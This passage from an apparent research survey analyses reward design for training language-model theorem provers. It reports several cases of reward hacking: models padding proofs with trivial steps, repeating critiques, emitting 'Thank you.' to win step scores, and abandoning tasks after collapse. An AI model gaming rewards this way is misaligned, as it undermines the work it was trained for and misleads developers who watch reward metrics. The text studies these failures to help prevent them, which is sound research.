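The results also suggest that TacticZero did not learn to collect partial credit instead of finishing proofs. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with 68 for E, the best of three automated provers when each could use all the available facts. Its successful searches took 11.72 steps on average, well below the limit of 50. Wu and colleagues had chosen theorems known to be provable with these tactics, so p was probably high for many of them. Their published comparisons vary the search strategy but not the rewards, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

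### One-time bonuses and combined scores

Giving each bonus only once is a simple way to stop credit from accumulating. Wang and colleagues let their reward functions track what had already happened in an attempt, so that picking up the key could earn a bonus only the first time. They note that a one-time bonus can still change which behavior has the highest return. But its total doesn't grow with H, and walking in circles earns nothing more.

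Limiting the total bonus is harder for proofs than for a grid world with one key, because a prover creates its own subgoals and can always create another. Giving a bonus once per subgoal limits the total only if the developer lists the subgoals in advance or can recognize trivial ones.

Repeats can be hard to recognize. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and earns a process reward when they resemble human critiques. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques. Its responses became very long, its process reward rose, and its reward for the final outcome fell. The developers then instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

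Another option is to average the step scores so that the total cannot exceed the maximum score for a single step. Averages reward padding too, because extra correct steps dilute a mistake. An attempt with four correct steps and one wrong step averages 0.8. Splitting each correct step into five raises the average to 20/21, or about 0.95, without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed this in training. Its reward weighted the step average at 40% and the verdict on the whole solution at 60%, and models learned to break simple operations into too many steps.

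In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary mathematics problems, without a proof assistant, and used a second model to score each step of a solution. The return is normally the sum of those scores. They replaced the sum with the lowest score, so that adding another good step can't raise the return, and compared the two methods.

One of their examples shows the problem with summing step scores. A response began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of an attempted solution that contained mistakes. The thinking steps scored 2.71 in total and the solution steps −0.17. Training on the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, which pushes a model toward thinking about problems without solving them. Training on the minimum made every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first incorrect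 step.

When step scores were summed, training on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a verified reward for the correct answer. By step 80, the model's average benchmark score was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. When the minimum step score was used instead, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps, and the best models averaged 49.3 without verified rewards and 53.3 with them. This is strong evidence against summing such scores, though the scorer could be wrong about a step in a way that Lean's elaborator cannot. Even without such errors, a prover could collect a sum of step rewards from harmless tactics, because they are valid in Lean.

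Scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step keeps step scores from adding up, but longer attempts still carry more risk. Suppose a sound step scores 0.9, a mistake scores −0.5, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. A fifty-step solution has a 0.077 probability of containing no mistakes, so its expected minimum is about −0.39. A response with one safe, useless step gets 0.9. By the break-even formula, a correct solution would need an additional reward of about 16.8 to make the fifty-step attempt worthwhile.

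Cheng and colleagues saw models turn to very short responses when trained on step scores alone, even with the minimum. After about training step 270, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to write "Thank you." or nothing at all. The scorer judged each step without information about whether more would follow, and it gave these openings high scores. Verified rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this.

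GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a number that determines whether training makes the token more or less likely. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in each failed attempt, and gives the tokens before that mistake a higher advantage than the rest. A setting called λ controls how much credit the earlier tokens get, and a final adjustment makes the average advantage zero.

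Consider a group of equally long attempts in which a quarter are correct and the others go wrong halfway through:

| Tokens | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct attempt | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Before the first mistake | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| From the first mistake on | −1.12 | −0.79 |

At λ = 0.5, training encourages the valid text in failed attempts, so a model can gain by writing more of it before making a mistake. At λ = 0, training still discourages that text, but less than the text after the mistake. Han and colleagues use λ = 0 for this reason. They also treat any attempt that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token.

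### When every step has a cost

A developer might try to prevent padding by charging for each step. This can make giving up the better option. Suppose each tactic costs 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 1. A successful proof takes 20 tactics and returns 0.8. A failed attempt uses the whole budget and returns −0.01H. If the policy can stop immediately and receive 0, then

p* = 0.01H / (0.8 + 0.01H)

| H | Return of a failed attempt | p* |
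|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 50 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 0.56 |

In all three cases, a policy that proves the theorem one time in twenty receives more reward by stopping immediately. Even a penalty of 0.01 per step outweighs the rare success, because it applies at every step of every failed attempt.

The problem arises only if the agent can stop early and receive a smaller penalty than it would for continuing and failing. In TacticZero, an attempt ended when the agent found a proof or ran out of steps, so the agent could not avoid the deduction of 0.1 by giving up. If it could have stopped before the first tactic and received only the penalty of 5, stopping would have had a higher return than an attempt with f = −10 whenever p was below 0.33, or below 0.2 with the larger reward. A language model that writes a whole proof at once can usually stop early by ending its text. If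 the system ends an attempt at the first error, a deliberate mistake has the same effect.

A model may also respond by changing what counts as a step. Cheng and colleagues tried a version of their method that subtracted a baseline in a way that penalized responses with more steps when the total scores were equal. The model learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step. A penalty per tactic could have a similar effect in Lean, where the two-line and five-line scripts for A ∧ B ∧ A produce the same proof term but would receive different penalties.

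Penalizing every unfinished attempt for its unused steps removes the advantage of stopping. A policy that gives up immediately then receives the same 0.01H penalty as one that tries and fails, and p* falls to zero. Padding a successful proof still lowers its return. But every failed attempt now has the same return, so GRPO again gets no learning signal from a group in which all attempts fail.

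## Is collecting partial credit truly optimal, or only the best the learner can reach?

The break-even probability compares only two policies, and the better one may not be optimal. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any possible policy, including those far beyond the ability of any current model. With R = 1 and a partial credit of 0.2, a policy that always proved the theorem would have five times the return of the one that collects partial credit.

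### A provable theorem has a perfect policy

Lean tactics are effectively deterministic. The same script gives the same result as long as the versions of Lean and its libraries stay the same and no time limit interferes. If a theorem has an accepted proof that fits within the step budget, then one possible policy writes exactly that proof on every attempt and succeeds with probability 1, even if the current model would find the proof only once in a million attempts.

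If every accepted proof has a higher return than every failed attempt, it follows that the optimal policy always proves the theorem:

1. An expected return is an average over attempts, so it can't be higher than the return of the best single attempt.
2. Because tactics are deterministic, some policy repeats that best attempt every time and reaches this maximum.
3. The best attempt is an accepted proof, since every accepted proof has a higher return than every failure.

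This argument does not depend on the current model's success probability. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the argument holds as long as one accepted proof has a higher return than every failure. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their reward for workspace tasks, even though that reward can favor the less successful of two imperfect policies.

A prover's failures come from its own choice of tactics, which training can change. The argument would not hold if they came from the environment. In the grid world of Littman and colleagues, for example, every policy that takes the second route has the same probability of slipping.

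### When the credit changes the optimum

Credit that builds up over an attempt can invalidate the third step. In the earlier example with 0.02 per valid tactic, harmless tactics alone returned more than the bare proof, but a proof padded with them returned the most. The optimal policy there still proves the theorem, but only after adding as much padding as the budget allows.

The optimal policy abandons the proof altogether only if useless steps earn more reward than the steps of the proof. Suppose a developer gives 0.1 for every fact proved with `have`, however trivial, and 0.02 for any other valid tactic. The shortest proof takes 20 ordinary tactics, and R = 1.

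| Attempt | Return |
|---|---|
| The 20-step proof alone | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| 80 trivial facts, then the proof | 8 + 0.4 + 1 = 9.4 |
| 100 trivial facts and no proof | 10 |

Replacing the last 20 trivial facts with the proof gives up 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 in partial credit and gains only 1. The optimal policy therefore never proves the theorem, although a perfect prover could do so every time.

The remedy depends on whether the optimal policy proves the theorem. If it does, a model that collects partial credit instead has fallen short of the optimum, and better exploration or a stronger model may help. If it doesn't, a better learner will just find the trivial facts sooner, and the developer has to change the reward.

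### Two different rewards almost always disagree about some policies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied when a developer can safely train on one reward function in place of another. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another policy under the first function but a lower one under the second.

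Here the two functions could be the kernel-verified reward alone and that reward plus partial credit. Suppose each attempt ends in an accepted proof with probability p, an unfinished attempt without errors with probability y, or an error. If an accepted proof gets a reward of R = 1 and the second function also gives 0.2 for an unfinished attempt without errors, the expected return is p under the first function and p + 0.2y under the second.

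| Policy | p | y | Kernel-verified reward only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

A policy can prove the theorem less often than another and still earn more reward once partial credit counts. Shrinking the credit doesn't rule this out. With a credit of 0.001, a policy still gains if its chance of proving the theorem falls by 0.0001 while its average partial progress rises by 0.2.

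The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of it. On such a set, two reward functions will disagree somewhere unless one of them gives every policy the same expected return or both put the policies in the same order. This is because an expected return adds up the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. If two reward functions assign different rewards, some small change in the policy will usually raise one expected return and lower the other, and the theorem gives the exact exceptions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the same theorem as a special case of a more general result.

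Considering only very good policies doesn't help either, because Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the optimum. In the example above, a policy that proves the theorem 99% of the time and otherwise makes an error earns 0.99 under both functions. A policy that proves it 98.9% of the time and otherwise stops safely earns 0.989 from proofs alone but 0.9912 with partial credit.

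The two functions can still have the same optimal policy. In the same example, p + 0.2y is largest when p = 1, so always proving the theorem is optimal under both. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's reward is 1 for each. Cleaning all three is best by either measure. The measures differ only in how they rank partial jobs. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

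The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find a policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They chose a strict definition because they couldn't assume that a learner would reach an optimal policy, or predict which policies it would pass through first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it.

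The disagreement between the two rewards depends on policies that mix outcomes. Suppose the only policies available were to always prove the theorem, always stop safely and always make an error. They would earn 1, 0 and 0 from proofs alone, and 1, 0.2 and 0 with partial credit, so partial credit would not reverse the ranking of any pair. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is a different and useful reward function that never reverses the original ranking of a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement left out. If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line, because two different rewards would then either agree on every pair or reverse every pair.

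A language model samples its text, so its policy is always stochastic and the result for stochastic policies applies. Partial credit will therefore favor the wrong policy in some comparisons, unless it leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping can. This matters in practice only if training runs into those comparisons.

### What keeps a model from the optimum

A real model may be too small to represent a policy that proves the theorem. It can also fail to reach a policy that it is able to represent. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, demonstrate this with a single choice among four options worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. Their policy gives each option a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If each score had its own adjustable parameter, a standard training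 method that follows the gradient of the expected reward would eventually settle on the best option. In their examples, only two parameters, u and v, determine all four scores:

| Reward of the option | Score in example 1 | Score in example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2v | −2v |
| 8 | −u | v |
| 7 | v | −u |
| 6 | 2u | 2u |

Both examples start with u = v = 3, where the best option, worth 9, has a probability of about six in a million. In example 1, training reaches that option. In example 2, it gets stuck at the option worth 8, because raising that option's score by 1 lowers the best option's score by 2. The model can still represent the best policy, since a very negative v makes the option worth 9 almost certain. Lin and colleagues used the exact gradient, so more samples would not have helped.

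The best option is equally rare at the start of both examples, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. The examples differ in how learning about one option affects the others. In example 1, setting u = v = −1 puts the scores in the same order as the rewards, but no setting does this in example 2. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that this kind of training reaches the best option if the model can reproduce the ranking of the rewards and meets one further condition. A prover could resemble example 2 if the habits that earn partial credit, such as writing short scripts of familiar tactics, make it less likely to write the long, risky scripts that finish proofs.

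Another obstacle is that one set of parameters has to serve many theorems. An ideal policy could store a separate proof for each, but training a language model on one theorem also changes what it writes for others. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the consequences for two tasks, each with one correct action out of two. Some of the model's parameters belong to one task and one is shared. If p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities, then during training p₁ changes at a rate proportional to

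2[p₁(1 − p₁)]² − p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)

and p₂ follows the same rule with the two exchanged. The second term is interference from the other task. At p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.3, the rates are about −0.005 for p₁ and +0.078 for p₂. Training makes the model worse at the task it rarely solves, because improving the other one raises the total reward faster.

This setup has no partial credit, and the best policy solves both tasks. Learning eventually moves toward that policy, but once the model has mastered the easier task, it improves extremely slowly on the harder one because it produces so few successes to learn from. In simulations that started from low performance, about 20% of runs passed through a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. These plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the model directly on the correct answers. They also disappeared when the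 model chose actions at random during training, because it then kept practicing both tasks however badly it was doing.

Finally, some statements have no accepted proof within the budget, because they are false or their shortest proof is too long. Every policy has p = 0 on such a statement, so collecting partial credit is truly optimal. If these statements are common in a training set, a model with shared parameters could learn to stop early on them and then do the same on theorems it could prove.

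### A small model of practice

The following constructed example shows how partial credit and practice can interact. It has two variables. One is q, the share of attempts that seek a proof, while the rest collect partial credit. The other is p, the probability that a proof-seeking attempt succeeds. As before, R = 1, A = 0.2 and a failed proof-seeking attempt earns nothing. After each round of training:

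new q = q + 4q(1 − q)(pR − A)

new p = p × (1 + 0.2q)

Neither variable can go above 1. The first rule shifts attempts toward whichever policy earns more, but slowly when nearly all attempts are already of one kind. Under the second rule, p grows by 20% a round if every attempt seeks a proof and stays the same if none does. The constants 4 and 0.2 are arbitrary. The break-even probability is 0.2.

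In the first run, p starts at 0.05 and the learner seeks a proof in half of its attempts. Since pR − A is −0.15, q falls from 0.50 to 0.35 in the first round, while practice raises p to 0.055. In the next round, the learner seeks a proof less often and so gets less practice. In the second run, p starts at 0.25, so pR − A is +0.05. Both variables rise, q to 0.55 and p to 0.275, and each increase makes the next one larger.

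| Round | q, first run | p, first run | q, second run | p, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.059 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.064 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.064 | 1 | 1 |

In the first run, the average reward per attempt rises from 0.125 to 0.20 while finished proofs fall from 2.5 per hundred attempts to almost none, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the run had succeeded. Both runs have the same reward scheme and the same optimal policy, which earns 1 per attempt. The first run never gets near that policy because the model stops attempting full proofs before it can finish them often enough to earn more than it does from partial credit.

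A run that starts below break-even doesn't always end this way. If p starts at 0.15, q falls to 0.39, then recovers after p passes 0.2 in the fourth round, and reaches 0.74 by round 10. Even a run that starts at p = 0.05 can recover if 95% of its attempts seek a proof at first. In that case, q has fallen to 0.40 by the time p passes 0.2, after 11 rounds. The break-even probability therefore determines whether training raises or lowers q at a given moment, but the final result also depends on how fast p improves and how many attempts still seek a proof.

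The model leaves out at least two things that could rescue the first run. Practice on easier theorems might raise p on this one, and some of the tactics that earn partial credit might be useful in real proofs.

### Is a reward with the right optimum safe?

Even when the best policy proves the theorem, a learner given partial credit may not reach that policy with more training. The first run above is an example, though a constructed one. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a similar collapse in real training, with a reward that looks much safer.

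Wang trained language models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The model earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These changes mostly cancel over an attempt, so together they shift the return by at most 0.1 in either direction. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, the break-even probability of completing a task is at most about 0.02. A model with 4 billion parameters completed 49.5% of the tasks after training without the prediction reward, so the expected return clearly favored completing tasks.

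With the prediction reward, the same model's success rate peaked at 34% and fell to zero by training step 85. By the end, the model predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of every attempt and completed nothing. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too. Cutting the factor from 0.1 to 0.01 made no real difference.

The cause was how GRPO uses the rewards. It subtracts the group's average and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 therefore produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. (Wang's software did this over individual steps in a group instead of whole attempts, but the scale cancels in the same way.) The reward of 10 dominates when some attempts succeed, but in an all-fail group only small differences remain, and the division magnifies them to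 full size. Training then favors predictable behavior, which leads to fewer successes and more all-fail groups.

Wang tested this explanation by removing one ingredient at a time:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Tasks completed at the end |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, but without all-fail groups | 39.6% |
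| Same, but without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse only when Wang did it from the start. When Wang removed it in a run that had already spent 70 steps near zero, the success rate stayed at zero. This resembles the end of the first run in the practice example, where a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

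The evidence comes from a preprint by one researcher, many of the variants were trained only once, and the tasks were not theorem proving. Still, the breakdown shows that the objection fails even when p is far above break-even. The optimum depends on the returns, but GRPO rescales them separately in each group, so its updates don't always push toward a higher expected return.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that a filter meant to drop all-fail groups can miss them if the number it checks no longer represents success at the task. In a prover, a filter that drops groups with identical total rewards would keep an all-fail group whose attempts earned different amounts of partial credit. To drop that group, the filter would need to check whether the kernel accepted any of the proofs.

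Hu and colleagues deliberately keep all-fail groups. They acknowledge that the progress score becomes the entire objective in these groups, and they cite Wang's collapse as an example of what can go wrong. They argue that their reward is safe because it measures exact progress toward a known correct result. A count of valid Lean tactics doesn't measure progress toward a finished proof, so in an all-fail group it would give the highest reward to the attempt with the most valid tactics, whether or not they advanced the proof.

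## How does problem difficulty decide which policy wins?

The probability of success depends on both the policy and the theorem, so no single p can be compared with the break-even probability. Under the same reward, a prover may be far above break-even on a textbook exercise and far below it on a research result. Which policy earns the higher return over a whole training set depends on how many theorems fall on each side of break-even and whether the model can distinguish between them.

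### How often provers finish a proof

Researchers usually report pass@N, the share of theorems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the average over the problem set of p, the chance that a single attempt proves a given theorem.

The two standard competition sets are miniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems from high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and PutnamBench, which has 672 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares open provers on miniF2F at different numbers of attempts. *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports Mistral AI's own results for its prover on several sets, including FLTEval, whose tasks come from the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests general models and specialized provers on 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate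 level.

| Problem set | Prover and date of report | Attempts per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Leanabell-Prover, April 2025 | 32 | 59.8% |
| miniF2F | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, June 2026 | 32 | 88.1% |
| miniF2F | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, June 2026 | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| PutnamBench | Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | 8 | 87% |
| FLTEval | Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | 1 | 28.9% |
| FLTEval | Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | 8 | 43.2% |
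| ProofBench | Best four of 54 systems, October 2026 | 1 | 100% |
| ProofBench | Median of 54 systems, October 2026 | 1 | 58% |
| ProofBench | Lowest two of 54 systems, October 2026 | 1 | 0% |

The best systems have now proved every problem in both competition sets. Leanstral proves all of miniF2F. On PutnamBench, the best score was 462 of 660 problems until December 2025, when Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reached 637 of 672. Aleph completed the set in August 2026, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that reported all 672 by the end of September. Progress on graduate-level problems has been almost as fast. On *FormalProofBench*, an earlier version of ProofBench that is not directly comparable, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the best model proved 33.5% of 200 problems.

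Research-level problems still separate the systems. Leanstral proves 87% of FATE-H, a set of graduate-level problems in abstract algebra, but only 34% of FATE-X, the PhD-level set. The Lean project's lean-eval leaderboard covers harder results, such as the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, and Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved problems. The leaderboard doesn't count failed attempts, so we can't use it to estimate p.

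"Attempt" also means very different things across these figures. Rute (2026), writing in the Lean community's chat, points out that some developers count a run as one attempt even if it calls thousands of models. In Logical Intelligence's complete PutnamBench run, Aleph checked code with Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem. Logical Intelligence restarted unsolved problems with larger budgets, and the most expensive problem cost $1,468.74. In Kim and Yun's training, an attempt is a single text of at most 1,024 tokens.

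The budget alone can move a theorem from one side of break-even to the other. With eight attempts per problem, Leanstral solved this many PutnamBench problems at different token limits:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved, of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

On ProofBench, Aleph failed four times to prove an algebraic geometry problem with a limit of $75, then proved it for $113 when Vals AI raised the limit. A low success rate can also have little to do with mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16%, although nearly every proof it submitted was correct, because it usually ran out of its 40 turns without submitting anything. For the reward comparison, the relevant p is the success rate at the budget the training run allows.

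### An average hides very different theorems

The two FLTEval figures show that p varies widely across tasks. If Leanstral had the same 28.9% chance on every task, eight independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.711⁸, or about 93% of them, but they solve only 43.2%. Leanstral must therefore succeed fairly often on some tasks and almost never on the rest, which make up more than half the set.

Goedel-Prover-V2-32B has a similar split on miniF2F. It proves about 215 of the 244 problems within 32 attempts, but raising the limit to 8,192 attempts adds only about ten more and leaves 19 unproved. If the model fails all 8,192 attempts at a theorem, p for that theorem is probably below 0.0004. Such a theorem would be below break-even if a failed attempt lost even a little partial credit, while many of the 215 are well above it.

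Seeking proofs would be the worse policy for most FLTEval tasks, even though an average p of 0.29 would exceed a break-even probability of 0.2.

### Training theorems that never yield a proof

Training sets contain many more unproved statements than benchmarks do. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.52 million formal statements and had verified proofs with explanatory comments for 0.22 million, or 14%. The share varied with the source of the problems:

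| Source | Statements | With verified proof and comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Workbook | 140,000 | 40,000 | 29% |
| PromptCoT | 90,000 | 20,000 | 22% |
| NuminaMath | 520,000 | 97,000 | 19% |
| STP-Lean | 400,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| AoPS | 370,000 | 26,000 | 7% |

This is only a rough guide to the unsolved share. Zhang and colleagues wrote comments for just part of their data, so they may have had proofs of other statements. The models that searched for proofs in 2025 were also much weaker than today's best.

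Even theorems with known proofs can go unsolved in training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) built a training set of 9,600 theorems, nearly all of which an earlier, very compute-intensive search had proved. Given 32 attempts at each theorem, the starting model proved 7,707 and failed on the other 1,893, about 20%.

Some of the unsolved statements in a training set have no proof because the translation into Lean went wrong. A missing condition can make a true theorem false. People translated PutnamBench's 672 statements by hand, and Aleph still corrected errors in 28 of them, or about 4%. The benchmark's developers accepted every correction. A faulty translation can be too easy instead of false, but Logical Intelligence mentions counterexamples to 15 statements in its account of an earlier run.

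Most large training sets rely on machine translation. Zhang and colleagues checked their translations with the Lean compiler, which tests whether a statement is well formed but not whether it is true. Vals AI considers faulty translation a particular risk when models do the translating, so the share of false statements is probably above 4%, though it is unclear by how much. A test of Leanstral on software gives some indication. The model wrote properties that programs in 57 code repositories should have and tried to prove each one. If four attempts failed, it tried to prove the opposite. It flagged 47 properties as violated, but only 11 pointed to real bugs. Many of the other 36 were probably false because Leanstral had misjudged what the code was supposed to do.

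Collecting partial credit is optimal on false statements, as on any statement without a proof. Failures alone don't show that a statement is false, since 32 attempts at a true theorem with p = 0.001 will all fail 97% of the time. Mistral AI avoids part of this problem in training by letting the model either prove or disprove each statement. The model can then earn the kernel-verified reward by refuting a false statement, so its probability of success on that statement is above zero.

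### The comparison on a mixed set

Suppose the rewards are those of the first example, with R = 1, a certain credit of 0.2 and nothing for a failed proof, so that p* is 0.2. The training set contains three kinds of theorem:

| Share of theorems | p | Expected return from seeking a proof | Return from collecting credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

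A model that cannot tell the theorems apart has to treat them all alike. If it always seeks a proof, its average return is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.315

If it always collects credit, it earns 0.2. It therefore does best by always seeking proofs, including on theorems where this loses reward.

A model that recognizes the harder half can seek proofs on the easy theorems and collect credit on the others:

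0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The policy earns 27% more reward than it would if it always sought proofs. It finishes 30 proofs per hundred attempts instead of 31.5, so a developer who watches the overall success rate would see little change, even though the policy has stopped proving anything in the harder half of the training set.

A better sense of difficulty makes the outcome worse here, though it is usually welcome, and it doesn't have to be very accurate to do so. If the model misjudges a fraction e of the theorems of each kind, its average return is 0.40 − 0.285e, which stays above 0.315 as long as e is below about 0.30. Superficial signs such as a long statement or an unfamiliar definition might be enough for the model to reach that accuracy.

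GRPO also makes its comparison one theorem at a time. For example, take 32 attempts at a theorem with p = 0.05, half of which seek a proof. A typical result is 16 attempts that earn 0.2, one accepted proof that earns 1, and 15 failures that earn 0. The average reward is 0.131. Before GRPO rescales the differences, the attempts compare with that average as follows:

| Attempts | Number | Difference from the average | Total |
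|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | 1 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| Failed proof attempts | 15 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| Credit-collecting attempts | 16 | +0.07 | +1.10 |

Training encourages the one accepted proof far more than any other attempt, but the proof-seeking attempts together lose 1.10 and the credit-collecting attempts together gain 1.10. With p = 0.6, the totals would favor seeking proofs. The updates from the two theorems partly cancel if the model cannot tell the theorems apart. If it can, training may teach it to seek proofs on one and collect partial credit on the other.

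Kim and Yun adjust their tactic scores to the difficulty of the theorem by subtracting the share of attempts that succeeded, which is an estimate of p. They intended this to make the penalties for failure smaller on hard problems. In a failed attempt, a tactic before the first error scores −0.05 − 0.6 = −0.65 on a theorem that the model proves 60% of the time, but only −0.05 on one it never proves. However, the difference between a sound tactic and a faulty one is 0.05 on every theorem. This is small next to the other scores on a theorem the model often proves, but on one it never proves, the penalty for a faulty tactic is twice that for a sound one.

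### How the balance moves

Suppose practice on the easy theorems also raises p on the middle group from 0.05 to 0.25. Seeking proofs then earns more than collecting partial credit on 80% of the set, and the best policy that distinguishes the three groups earns an average of 0.415. The model may be slow to learn to seek proofs on the middle group because doing so earns only 0.05 more per attempt, especially if it rarely attempts those proofs now.

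Adding hard theorems can make a model stop seeking proofs, even of theorems it can already prove. Adding 600 theorems with p = 0.001 to 1,000 in the original proportions lowers the average return for always seeking a proof from 0.315 to 0.197, just below the 0.2 for collecting credit. A model that cannot tell the theorems apart then does best by never seeking a proof. Once it learns this policy, it stops proving even the theorems it used to prove 60% of the time, and its output falls from about 316 proofs per pass through the set to none.

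The same hard theorems would do less harm if the model could distinguish them from easy ones. With the set mostly hard, it would earn partial credit on the 600 new theorems and still prove the easy ones. When the set is easier, though, such a model proves fewer of the hard theorems than one that can't make the distinction.

People who build problem sets often look for harder problems as provers improve. The Lean project wanted most, but not all, of lean-eval's problems to be out of reach at launch. Its organizers usually dropped any problem that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, could solve in one query. That makes sense for a benchmark, because a low initial score leaves room to measure progress. But a training set chosen this way would start with p close to zero on most of its theorems.

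Ji and colleagues made the opposite selection, keeping statements with success rates between one in eight and one in two. This left about 3,800 statements for one prover and 1,700 for another. The filter removes most hopeless theorems, but also most theorems that the model could learn to prove for the first time. Its lower limit of one in eight is still below the 0.2 threshold in the example. The right set also changes as the model learns, so a developer would have to remeasure success rates to keep the theorems at about the same difficulty.

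### One attempt or many

A proof assistant makes it cheap to discard failures, so users can sample many proofs and keep any that the kernel accepts. If a policy has p = 0.01 on a theorem, the probability of at least one proof in 256 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

A policy that never completes a proof is useless, however many attempts the user takes. But when each attempt is rewarded separately, that policy receives an average reward of 0.2 from partial credit, twenty times the 0.01 received by a policy that completes a proof with probability p = 0.01.

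In the mixed set, this difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. The table compares a policy that always attempts a full proof with the one that collects partial credit on the harder half of the problems.

| Attempts per theorem | Theorems proved, always seeking | Theorems proved, skipping the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 60% | 50% |
| 64 | 80% | 50% |
| 256 | 85% | 50% |

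With one attempt, the two policies perform nearly the same. With 64 attempts, the policy that earns less reward proves 60% more theorems. Training can therefore raise the average reward while losing most of the proofs that extra sampling would have found.

The usual training setup makes this mismatch worse. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers often test provers with 32 to 1,024 attempts per theorem, but compute limits rarely allow more than 8 to 32 in training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the larger tests will probably find a proof, but 32 training attempts will all fail about 72% of the time.

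If the developer instead rewarded each batch of 256 attempts rather than each attempt, giving 1 to a batch with at least one proof and 0.2 to a batch of credit-collecting attempts, the break-even value of p would fall from 0.2 to about 0.0009. A proof would still earn five times as much as the partial credit.

He and colleagues work out which theorems matter for a given number of attempts. They start from a limit in GRPO that stops encouraging an attempt once an update has raised its probability by about 20%, and ask what such an increase does to pass@N:

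| Initial p | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.5 percentage points | None |
| 1/512 | 0.04 percentage points | 6.7 percentage points |

A theorem with p = 1/8 is almost certain to yield a proof within 512 attempts. In general, increasing p helps pass@N most when p is around 1/N. Improving pass@N therefore depends on making rare proofs more likely, which adds almost nothing to the average reward of a single attempt.

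### What training did to rare proofs

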